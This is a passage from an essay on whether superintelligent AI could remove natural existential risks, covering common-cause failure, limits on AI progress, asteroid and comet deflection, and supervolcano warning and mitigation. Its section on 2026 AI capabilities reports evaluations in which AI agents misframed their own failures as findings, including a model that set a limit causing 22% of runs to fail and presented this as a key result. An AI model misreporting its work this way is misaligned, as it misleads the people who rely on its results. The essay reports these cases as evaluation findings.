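Engineers call this common-cause failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had emergency diesel generators, with batteries as backup. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the generators and some of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted. *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), quotes an official who described the wave as "bypassing several safety layers". The agency still endorsed defence in depth. Its findings, as reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, call for layers that are independent and diverse enough that a single hazard cannot challenge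 them all at once.

Events can also combine in less obvious ways. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra flights to this one, and the congestion forced planes to use the same route for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

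If a single AI forecasts hazards, directs the emergency response and manages the food stores, one failure of that AI could compromise all three, even if its goals are perfectly good. It could wrongly conclude that some hazard is impossible, and then neither prevent it nor prepare for it. An attacker could disable it, or a disaster could cut off its electricity just when people needed it.

Suppose prevention, response and resilience each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures happen because the AI fails, which it does 1 time in 1,000, causing all three layers to fail together. The chance of losing all three is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. Once prevention has failed, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the AI is the reason, so the response fails about 11% of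 the time instead of 1%. If the response has failed too, the AI has very probably failed, and resilience fails about 93% of the time. Improving the separate layers cannot bring the total below 1 in 1,000, because those improvements don't make the AI more reliable.

Such an AI could still reduce the risk substantially. Human defences share weaknesses, such as dependence on the same power grids and trade routes. If they fail together 1 time in 100, an AI that fails 1 time in 1,000 would reduce the risk tenfold. But the AI's own failure rate would limit how far the risk could fall. Keeping some defences outside its control, such as food stores that people can run without it, could lower that limit. So could using several AIs that different teams have built in different ways, since copies of one system would probably share its mistakes. However, each additional AI would also have to be aligned,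 or it would add a new danger.

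## What greater intelligence can speed up and what it cannot

Even a perfectly reliable AI would need time to work out how to protect humanity from a hazard, and somebody would then have to build the protection. The third premise of the strong claim is that the AI would find the answer in time. This premise is more plausible if most of the delay comes from a shortage of good ideas rather than from things that better thinking would not change.

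### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Lake Nyos is an encouraging example. Engineers already knew how to extract gas from a lake, so they could have protected the people around Nyos years before the disaster if anyone had known about the danger.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a shortage of ideas also holds back much of biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he estimated that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. For example, the gene-editing method CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but it took 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used to edit genes in general. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Amodei concluded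 that with many more talented researchers, these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

The AI he has in mind would supply the researchers. It would run as millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking every year. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases, including any that could cause a natural pandemic. If AI systems can also do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress could become extremely fast. Writers on AI call this an intelligence explosion.

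### Factories that build factories

A design has to be built before it protects anyone, and protecting a whole planet could require an enormous amount of construction. Defenders of the strong claim can reply that AI would run the factories too. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expected robots that build more robots to get better at it with experience, so that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

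Suppose the number of robots doubles every year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total time never reaches six years, however many doublings there are. No real economy could double without end in six years, so physical limits must stop the acceleration at some point.

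The physicist Damon Binder made a more cautious estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumed that AI and robots do all the work and that technology otherwise stays the same. He combined US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it used all its output to make more equipment. At a growth rate of g a year, output doubles every ln(2)/g years.

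The table gives his results for plants that run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining, including for fossil fuels, needs twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
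| Delivery and construction take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference because a $30,000 robot could do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Even at the slowest rate in the table, output would grow about a thousandfold in 22 years. A project costing 100 times today's annual output would then take about a tenth of one year's output.

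These rates apply to an economy that already consists largely of heavy industry. Machinery makes up 17% of the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model but only 1% of the present US economy, and he thinks the change would take several years. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* also argued that energy needs would make a solar-powered factory take significantly longer to copy itself than Davidson and Hadshar had assumed. Binder separately calculated that running everything on solar power and batteries would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, a larger slowdown than the table allows for. Output would still double in about a year and a half. Unless his figures are badly wrong, cost alone would rarely rule out a protective measure for long in a fully automated economy.

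### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei does not expect a very intelligent AI to transform the world overnight. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots does not help much if there are too few planes. He lists five factors that could hold back even an extremely capable AI.

One limit is the speed of physical processes. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If a cure requires 20 experiments in sequence and each takes six months, finding it takes ten years, even if the AI plans every experiment instantly. A spacecraft sent to deflect an asteroid may need months or years to reach it.

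Another limit is missing data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Volcanologists have a similar problem with supereruptions.

Some systems are also chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately offsets about ten doublings, so it extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The magnetic fields that produce solar flares are turbulent, so even a superintelligence might be unable to predict the date of a flare months ahead.

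Human constraints include laws, habits and people's right not to be harmed, and Amodei expects an aligned AI to respect them all. For example, a vaccine against a new natural disease would still have to go through trials in human volunteers. Intelligence also cannot change the laws of physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so no signal from a gamma-ray burst could reach Earth before the burst's own radiation.

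Amodei thinks an AI could find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical law. It might replace slow animal experiments with quicker laboratory methods, or build instruments to collect the missing data. If it found a dangerous asteroid decades before impact, a spacecraft would have plenty of time to get there.

A long delay adds little natural risk. At Ord's rate of about one in a million a year, having protection ready in 50 years instead of 5 adds about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a natural catastrophe. On his figures for all risks other than AI, which come mostly from human activity, the same 45-year delay adds about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Slow progress is therefore a much more serious problem for reducing human-made risks.

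### Events too rare to study

No supereruption has happened since scientists began measuring eruptions with instruments. An AI would have to wait about 170,000 years to observe ten of them, even at the higher of the two estimated rates given earlier, one every 17,000 years. It could learn a lot from old ash deposits, smaller eruptions and computer models. But without observing a supereruption, it could not be sure that the largest eruptions begin the same way as smaller ones.

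Suppose scientists suspect that a pattern of ground movement comes before every supereruption. They can find out fairly quickly how often the pattern appears without an eruption, because there are many quiet years to study, but they cannot confirm that it comes before a supereruption until one happens. Even if it always does, it would produce about 170 false alarms for every supereruption if it also appeared in 1% of ordinary years.

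Models that seem accurate can fail badly in use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Researchers could discover the problem because sepsis is common. A superintelligence would presumably build a better model of supereruptions, but it would still have none to test the model on.

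Rarity matters less when scientists can watch many similar objects at once. Stars very rarely explode near Earth, but astronomers can learn from explosions all over the sky. Supereruptions are harder to study this way because there are far fewer supervolcanoes to watch.

### What AI systems could do in 2026

Mathematics avoids most of Amodei's limits, because it requires no laboratory and a computer can check the result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, which he had spent months guiding. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that Lean's user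 community confirmed it the next day.

AI systems did much worse at research that no computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions from two unpublished papers on machine learning. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

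The agent had promising ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then treated the failures as important findings. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, it mostly added caveats. Another system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work.

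The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested AI systems on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

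Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, although the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged about 82%. If these scores are comparable with the earlier ones, the best result rose by 17 percentage points in about a month. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because an earlier Claude model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

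Another Epoch project tested whether AI could invent new machine learning methods, an ability that matters for an intelligence explosion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to match the gains from a training technique that human researchers had recently invented and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of those gains, even though the models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

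Defenders of the strong claim can reply that these results are evidence about how far away a superintelligence is, but do not show what it could do once it existed. Abandoning a good idea too early and misreading a failed experiment are errors of judgement, and a superintelligence by definition has better judgement than the best human researchers. Similarly, the Riemann proof does not show that an AI would be equally successful with volcanoes.

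Amodei's limits are different because they would apply to any intelligence, however great. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a footnote in which he predicted that AI would keep getting smarter but that other factors would increasingly limit its effect. A commenter there thought he had neglected how much more powerful than human researchers AI could become. The commenter allowed that some limits might be absolute, but did not see how anyone could be confident that there was no way around most of Amodei's bottlenecks.

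That is a good reason not to call a measure impossible just because nobody knows how to do it. But the strong claim is true only if there is a way around every obstacle that leaves humanity exposed to an existential risk, and not knowing whether there is such a way doesn't show that there is.

### How quickly people and organisations change

Human constraints might slow progress even if AI keeps improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect both to happen. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, based partly on the test by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three helped to write. Epoch's results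 also suggest that there is a gap, but the rise in its scores makes it less clear that the gap is growing.

Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat this barrier as permanent. They want researchers to ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation, and how regulators could work differently. Amodei suggests similar improvements to trials. The disagreement is mostly about speed. Kapoor and colleagues cite his essay as an example of company leaders expecting a century of progress within a few years, and think that people with this outlook often ignore institutional obstacles.

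Competition might force institutions to move faster. In Binder's model, if two countries start out equal and one reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. In *How fast is post AGI growth*, a Forethought interview about his work, Binder discussed why this makes restraint unstable and defended roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. But competition rewards whatever makes a country richer or stronger, so it could produce factories and weapons quickly without much protection against a supervolcano, because that protection gives a country no advantage over a rival.

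### Three kinds of obstacle

Apart from politics and law, three things can stop humanity from protecting itself against a hazard: missing knowledge, slow or costly construction, and physical impossibility.

A superintelligence should help most where we lack knowledge, especially if reasoning, simulation or quick experiments could supply it. It would help less where the necessary data can come only from an event that happens once in thousands of years.

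Automated industry could make expensive construction affordable, but some work would remain slow. Even with more drilling equipment, for example, heat would still take time to flow out of the rock around a magma chamber. A project that takes thousands of years could still succeed, but it would leave people exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

If a measure is physically impossible, neither better ideas nor more factories will help, though a different measure might still reduce the harm from the same hazard. People may never be able to stop a distant star from exploding, but food stores or shelters could help them survive some of the effects.

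It can be hard to tell whether a measure is impossible or just undiscovered, since in both cases nobody can describe how to do it. Physics sometimes settles the question, because engineers can calculate how much energy it would take to move an asteroid, or how fast heat can pass through rock, without guessing what a superintelligence might invent.

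## Asteroids and comets

Asteroid impacts are the closest of all natural hazards to being preventable. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's orbit decades ahead. In March 2021, radar measurements of the asteroid Apophis reduced the uncertainty in its predicted position for a 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few. *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), from the European Space Agency's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, reports that the measurements also helped rule out a collision in 2068. Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives slightly early or late will miss.

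### How hard to push

A spacecraft can delay an asteroid by pushing it forwards. The push moves the asteroid into a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. On a nearly circular orbit, raising the speed by a small fraction lengthens each lap by three times that fraction. The delay grows with every lap, and after a time t the asteroid is about 3 × Δv × t behind where it would have been, where Δv is the change in speed. To turn a direct hit into a miss, this distance has to be at least Earth's radius R:

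Δv ≈ R / (3t).

Shifting an asteroid's path by one Earth radius (6,371 km) requires changing its speed by about 7 cm/s if the push comes one year before impact, or about 0.7 cm/s if it comes ten years before.

The rule is approximate. Earth's gravity pulls passing objects in, so an asteroid approaching at 15 km/s must be moved about a quarter farther. The factor of three also applies only if the asteroid orbits the Sun at least about once before the impact date.

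### What DART did

NASA tested this kind of push on 26 September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about 580 kg into Dimorphos at roughly 6 km/s. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit from about 11.92 to 11.37 hours. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) cites a refined figure of 33.24 minutes for the reduction. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.7 mm/s. By the rule above, the same change would be enough to make an asteroid on course for Earth miss, given about 25 years of warning.

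Part of that push came from debris, because rock flying off the asteroid pushes it the other way. The momentum factor β is the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought, so β = 1 would mean that the debris added nothing. An early estimate was 3.6, but it depended on the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) gives a range of 2.2 to 4.9, depending on the asteroid's density.

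Two results from 2026 favour the low end. Volunteer astronomers timed 22 occasions when Didymos passed in front of a star, which helped researchers measure how much DART had shifted the pair's orbit around the Sun. NASA gives the change in speed as 11.7 micrometres per second. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) derives a β of 2.0 ± 0.3 for the pair. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris from images and got 2.13 ± 0.19 for Dimorphos. Both values mean that the debris roughly doubled the push from the impact.

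ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroids in November 2026 to inspect the damage. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos, which is now tumbling chaotically. Hundreds of boulders a few metres wide surround the pair. If a real deflection needed several spacecraft, the later ones might have to fly through similar debris and hit a tumbling target. A crater that wide also suggests much harder hits could break up a small asteroid, although the boulder fields elsewhere on Dimorphos look unchanged.

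### From 151 metres to 10 kilometres

An asteroid ten times as wide is a thousand times as heavy, so the same impact changes its speed a thousandth as much. The table scales DART's result up to larger asteroids, assuming the same density (about 1,435 kg per cubic metre, from Song and colleagues) and the same extra push from debris thrown off by the impact.

| Diameter | Speed change from one DART | DARTs needed with 10 years' warning | With 100 years' warning |
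|---|---|---|---|
| 151 m | 2.7 mm/s | 3 | 1 |
| 1 km | 0.009 mm/s | about 700 | about 70 |
| 10 km | 0.000009 mm/s | about 700,000 | about 70,000 |

A ten-tonne spacecraft at the same speed would deflect an asteroid as much as 17 DARTs, so about 40 of them could deflect the 1 km asteroid with ten years' warning. Deflecting the 10 km asteroid would take about 40,000. Even that is optimistic, because debris adds to the push only if it escapes, and a larger asteroid's gravity pulls slow debris back. To escape a 10 km asteroid, debris would have to leave at about 4.5 m/s. Many asteroids are also denser than Dimorphos.

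Nuclear explosives carry far more energy per tonne. A bomb that exploded near an asteroid would vaporise a thin layer of its surface, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid away. If, as a rough illustration, 5% of the energy went into vapour leaving at 2 km/s, one megaton would push as hard as 30,000 DARTs. With ten years' warning, about 25 kilotons would then be enough to deflect the 1 km asteroid, and 25 megatons the 10 km one. Nobody has tested this on an asteroid, and international law restricts nuclear explosions in space.

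### How many asteroids astronomers have found

In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe if they hit Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 20% of them, according to *Astronomy* (2025). They have now found about 95%, along with about 40% of those between 140 metres and 1 km and 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) gives lower figures of roughly 88% for the largest asteroids and 36% for all those over 140 metres.

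Finding an asteroid usually shows that it will miss Earth. Suppose an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits Earth every 500,000 years on average, which is within the usual range of estimates. Without a survey, the chance of an impact this century would be 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and none is on course for Earth, only the other 5% could hit, and the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. This is close to the Cambridge review's estimate of 1 in 120,000. Asteroids ten kilometres wide are much brighter, so astronomers have very probably found any on an orbit near Earth's.

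*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) argues that undiscovered asteroids probably follow orbits like those of known ones. A large population on quite different orbits could have stayed hidden only if surveys had a bias that went unnoticed throughout their history.

New telescopes will mostly find smaller asteroids, which threaten cities and regions but not humanity's survival. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey in June 2026. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to predict that the survey would detect about 127,000 near-Earth objects, including 72% of all those over 140 metres. Astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes at the start of December 2026.

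NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can find dark asteroids. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives a launch date of 2028, two years later than first planned, and a cost of $1.6 billion. The telescope should then need 10 to 12 years to meet Congress's target of finding 90% of asteroids over 140 metres.

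Since 2019 the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, has used a neural network called DeepStreaks to recognise the streaks that fast-moving asteroids leave in images. The network cut the time people spend checking candidates from several hours a day to less than ten minutes.

Better software could also find more asteroids in the same images. Rubin's standard software must detect an object at least twice a night on three nights within two weeks to calculate its orbit. In the simulation by Kurlander and colleagues, about 4% of all detections belonged to objects that never met this condition. Other algorithms might recover some of these objects, though none could find an asteroid too faint to leave any trace in the data.

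### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. According to The Space Review, they estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, and its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 soon rose above 1%. The chance peaked at about 3% in February 2025, then fell almost to zero within days.

It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth to rise before it drops to zero. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a strip 1.2 million km long. Earth fills about 1% of the strip, so the chance of impact is about 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 km and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero.

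If the asteroid had been on course for Earth, one spacecraft like DART could probably have deflected it. By the same scaling, the impact would change the speed of an asteroid 60 metres wide by about 4 cm/s, which would be enough if it happened two years before the asteroid reached Earth. But no such spacecraft was ready then or a year later. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that space officials had warned that humanity had no way to deflect an asteroid, even though DART had shown that deflection was possible.

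### A comet found months before impact

Long-period comets are much harder to stop than asteroids. They take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun and spend nearly all of that time too far away to see, so astronomers cannot catalogue them in advance. Astronomers discovered Comet NEOWISE, which is about 5 km wide, in March 2020, and it made its closest approach to Earth that July, at a distance of more than 100 million km. Comets cause only a small share of impacts, but they matter more now that surveys have found most of the large asteroids.

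Suppose astronomers find a 10 km comet six months before impact, and a spacecraft somehow reaches it three months later. The comet will not complete another orbit before impact, so the factor of three no longer applies. The push has to change the comet's velocity by about R/t, or 0.8 m/s. At a typical comet density of 500 kg per cubic metre, this would take about 30 million DART impacts. Under the earlier assumptions about nuclear explosives, it would take about 1,000 megatons, 20 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. The spacecraft would also meet the comet at tens of kilometres per second, so it would have to time the explosion to within a fraction of a second.

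Breaking up the comet might take less energy. If the pieces flew apart at up to 10 m/s, they would form a cloud about 79,000 km in radius by the time they reached Earth. If they were spread evenly across it, about 1/150 of the material would hit Earth, as much as in a comet nearly 2 km wide. Pushing the pieces apart at these speeds would take only about 3 megatons of energy, but most of the energy of an explosion at the surface would be lost to space, and large pieces might hold together. The same explosion a week before impact would be nearly useless because the cloud would be no wider than Earth when it arrived.

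The last option is shelter, since even an impact of this size might not kill everyone. A few months would be enough to evacuate the area around the impact site and move food and seeds to safer places. Most survivors would then depend on food produced without normal sunlight, as they would after a supervolcanic eruption.

### What a superintelligence could add

Earlier detection would help most with comets. A comet falling towards the Sun takes about two years to arrive from Saturn's distance and about twelve from Neptune's. If a spacecraft met the 10 km comet eight years before impact, a push of about 2.5 cm/s would be enough, and the nuclear yield needed would fall from 1,000 megatons to about 30. But a comet at Neptune's distance reflects only about a hundredth as much light to Earth as one at Saturn's. Seeing it would require much larger telescopes, or telescopes placed far from the Sun.

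A superintelligence could design these telescopes, and automated factories could make them affordable. The superintelligence could also keep spacecraft ready in space, so that no one would have to build one after a threat is detected. None of this appears to require new physics. So a measure that removes the danger probably exists for asteroids and most comets, as the second premise of the strong claim requires.

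The AI could not make a late push deflect an asteroid as well as an early one, and a large comet might arrive before the defence system was ready. Some objects would still arrive with little warning once it was ready. Astronomers discovered the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS in July 2025, four months before it passed closest to the Sun, and interstellar comets travel faster than ordinary ones. The deflection spacecraft could also fail, or someone could use them to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

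The gain this century would be small, because the existential risk from impacts is only 1 in a million by Ord's estimate. Over much longer periods, the gain could be large. If a 10 km object hits Earth about once in 100 million years, at least one impact in the next billion years is nearly certain without defences. Defences that fail 1 time in 100 would cut that chance to about 10%. The AI would have to keep searching throughout, because the gravity of Jupiter and the other planets keeps sending new asteroids from the main belt towards Earth's orbit.

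## Supervolcanoes

No known method can stop a supervolcano, a volcano that has had at least one supereruption, as simply as a small, early push can deflect an asteroid, because the supervolcano's heat lies in thousands of cubic kilometres of rock deep underground. An AI that could do nothing about supereruptions would leave natural risk almost unchanged, according to Ord's figures.

### How a supereruption kills

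Hot magma rising from the mantle melts part of the crust above it. This produces mostly a mush of crystals with some melt between them, which is too stiff to erupt. *Large silicic magma bodies and very large magnitude explosive eruptions* (Sparks, Blundy and colleagues, 2021) describes how melt separates from the mush, gathers in layers and can then collect in chambers in the upper crust. These chambers are short-lived by geological standards.

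If the rock above a chamber breaks, the pressure on the magma drops and the water dissolved in it forms bubbles. The magma swells into a froth and shatters into pumice and ash. In the smallest supereruptions, about 450 cubic kilometres of magma becomes 1,000 cubic kilometres of pumice and ash. The ground then sinks into the emptied chamber and leaves a basin called a caldera. Flows of hot ash can bury land up to 150 km away, and lighter ash can fall across much of a continent.

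A supervolcanic eruption would endanger people on other continents mainly through its effect on the climate. Sulphur dioxide from the eruption reaches the stratosphere and turns into droplets of sulphate, which reflect sunlight. No rain falls at that height to wash the droplets out, so the haze can last for years. *Possible Mitigation of Global Cooling due to Supervolcanic Eruption* (Xu, Ribar and colleagues, 2023) reports some estimates that a prehistoric Yellowstone eruption released about 100 times as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo, in the Philippines, did in 1991. Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for two years.

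A hundred times as much sulphur would cause less than a hundred times as much cooling, because droplets in a dense haze collide and merge into larger ones. For a given mass of sulphate, doubling the diameter of the droplets halves the area that blocks sunlight. The droplets also trap some of the heat leaving the Earth, which offsets part of the cooling.

Nobody knows how large the droplets were after past supereruptions, so estimates of the cooling vary. *Supervolcanic eruption* (Sparks, 2023) gives 3 to 5 °C for several years after Toba. According to NASA, earlier studies of such eruptions estimated 2 to 8 °C, but Zachary McGraw and colleagues simulated a range of droplet sizes and concluded that the cooling would probably not exceed 1.5 °C. McGraw thinks this could explain why no supereruption has left firm evidence of a global catastrophe.

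Even modest cooling can ruin harvests. *Anticipating future Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) 7 eruptions and their chilling impacts*, by Newhall, Self and Robock, describes the aftermath of the 1257 eruption of Rinjani in Indonesia. The eruption produced at most 40 cubic kilometres of magma, less than a tenth of the minimum for a supereruption. The next summer, heavy rain destroyed crops across Europe and grain prices rose in France. Archaeologists have found mass graves in London from about that time, with more than 10,000 skeletons. Some famines had begun before the eruption, so it cannot have caused all of these deaths.

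### How much warning there would be

*The Role of Tectonic Stress in Triggering Large Silicic Caldera Eruptions* (Cabaniss, Gregg and Grosfils, 2018) models a magma reservoir like those under New Zealand's Taupo Volcanic Zone. The study varied the supply of new magma and the forces from moving tectonic plates, and calculated when the surrounding rock would fail. The rock typically failed hundreds to thousands of years after new magma began to arrive. Gregg said in the University of Illinois' *Study suggests ample warning of supervolcano eruptions* that the ground would rise by tens to hundreds of metres in that time, with far more faulting and earthquakes than anyone has recorded at such a volcano.

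People would therefore know for generations that something was wrong, but might not know when the eruption would come. A rise of 100 metres over 1,000 years is only 10 cm a year, and parts of Yellowstone rose by about 7 cm a year in the mid-2000s without an eruption. Only the accumulated rise would be unmistakable, and even after a few centuries it would not be enough to predict the date of the eruption.

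Crystals from a supereruption in California suggest that the last stage before such an eruption is very short. Gualda and Sutton (2016), in *The Year Leading to a Supereruption*, studied quartz from the Bishop Tuff, the deposit it left. The crystals have thin, titanium-rich rims that probably grew once the pressure on the magma started to fall. Titanium diffuses across the boundary between rim and core until the eruption cools the crystal, so the amount of blurring at the boundary shows how long before the eruption the rim began to grow. More than 70% of the rims were less than a year old when the volcano erupted, and half were less than about four days old.

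These ages depend on how fast titanium moves through quartz, which geologists dispute. *Submillennial timescales of eruptible rhyolite magma* (Pitcher, Gualda and Geshi, 2026) cites two recent papers whose estimates of that speed would change a calculated time of 1,000 years to 1.2 million or 3.9 million. The same correction would lengthen Gualda and Sutton's four days to between 13 and 43 years.

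Pitcher and colleagues tested the slower rates at Aira, a caldera in southern Japan. A huge eruption there 30,000 years ago released 400 cubic kilometres of magma, and three much smaller eruptions occurred in the 3,500 years before it. If titanium moved through quartz as slowly as the two papers propose, the magma for all four eruptions must have sat side by side, ready to erupt, for hundreds of thousands of years. But a second mineral, plagioclase, gave short times that agreed with those calculated from the faster rate for quartz. Pitcher and colleagues concluded that the magma for the huge eruption had spent less than 1,000 years in a state fluid enough to erupt.

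All of this comes from models and old deposits. Smaller volcanoes show how hard the warning signs can be to interpret. *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions* describes a 2019 explosion at Stromboli, in Italy. The mixture of gases had been changing for 6 to 12 months, but the ground began to tilt measurably only 12 minutes before the explosion.

Machine learning has made faint signals easier to find. In 2025 Bing Li of Western University in Canada and colleagues used it to re-examine 15 years of recordings from Yellowstone, and found about ten times as many earthquakes as the existing catalogue listed. The same year, researchers from Stanford University and Italy found about four times as many as before at Campi Flegrei, a restless caldera near Naples, and could trace the faults around the rising ground much more clearly. Better catalogues show where rock is breaking. Most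 unrest at large calderas ends without an eruption, and volcanologists cannot yet use the catalogues to identify the exceptions.

Seismic surveys of the magma beneath large calderas typically cannot resolve anything smaller than 5 to 10 km across, so they could miss a pocket of several cubic kilometres of melt. Scientists also do not know which volcanoes can produce the largest eruptions, according to Cassidy and colleagues. An AI with automated factories could install instruments across every candidate volcano. This may be its most dependable contribution, because it requires no new physics and carries little risk.

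Evidence from Yellowstone, the best-studied supervolcano, is reassuring. Measurements of the rock's electrical conductivity show several separate bodies of magma under the caldera. According to EarthScope, each is only 9 to 15% melt, whereas magma generally must be about half melt to erupt. The bodies range from 49 to 440 cubic kilometres, while Yellowstone's three great eruptions produced 280 to 2,450 cubic kilometres.

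### Adding weight to a volcano

The longest list of prevention proposals that Cassidy and colleagues cite is by Denkenberger and Blair (2018), who found only five earlier ideas and extended them to 64. Some would let magma out or change its properties, others would strengthen the rock above it, and a few would break up the ash plume or provoke a smaller eruption early. They assessed 38 of the ideas for feasibility and risk, and preferred adding weight to the ground above the magma. They calculated that building dams to hold water there could delay an eruption by a century after one year of work, while piling up soil would take 15 years of work for the same delay. They considered these figures accurate only to within a factor of ten.

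A thin layer of water or soil above a magma chamber could delay an eruption by about a century. As a simple example, suppose magma needs 20 megapascals of extra pressure to break its roof and gains it steadily over 100,000 years. The pressure then rises by 0.02 megapascals per century, which is the pressure added by two metres of water or about one metre of soil.

The delay depends heavily on that slow, steady rise. If the same pressure builds up in 1,000 years, as the evidence from Aira and the model of Taupo suggest it might, offsetting one century of buildup would take 200 metres of water. The method would then work best during the long quiet period, when an eruption is least likely. It also leaves the magma in place, so each new century of delay would need more weight, and more magma might collect underneath. If a dam burst, the pressure on the roof would drop suddenly.

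### Cooling Yellowstone

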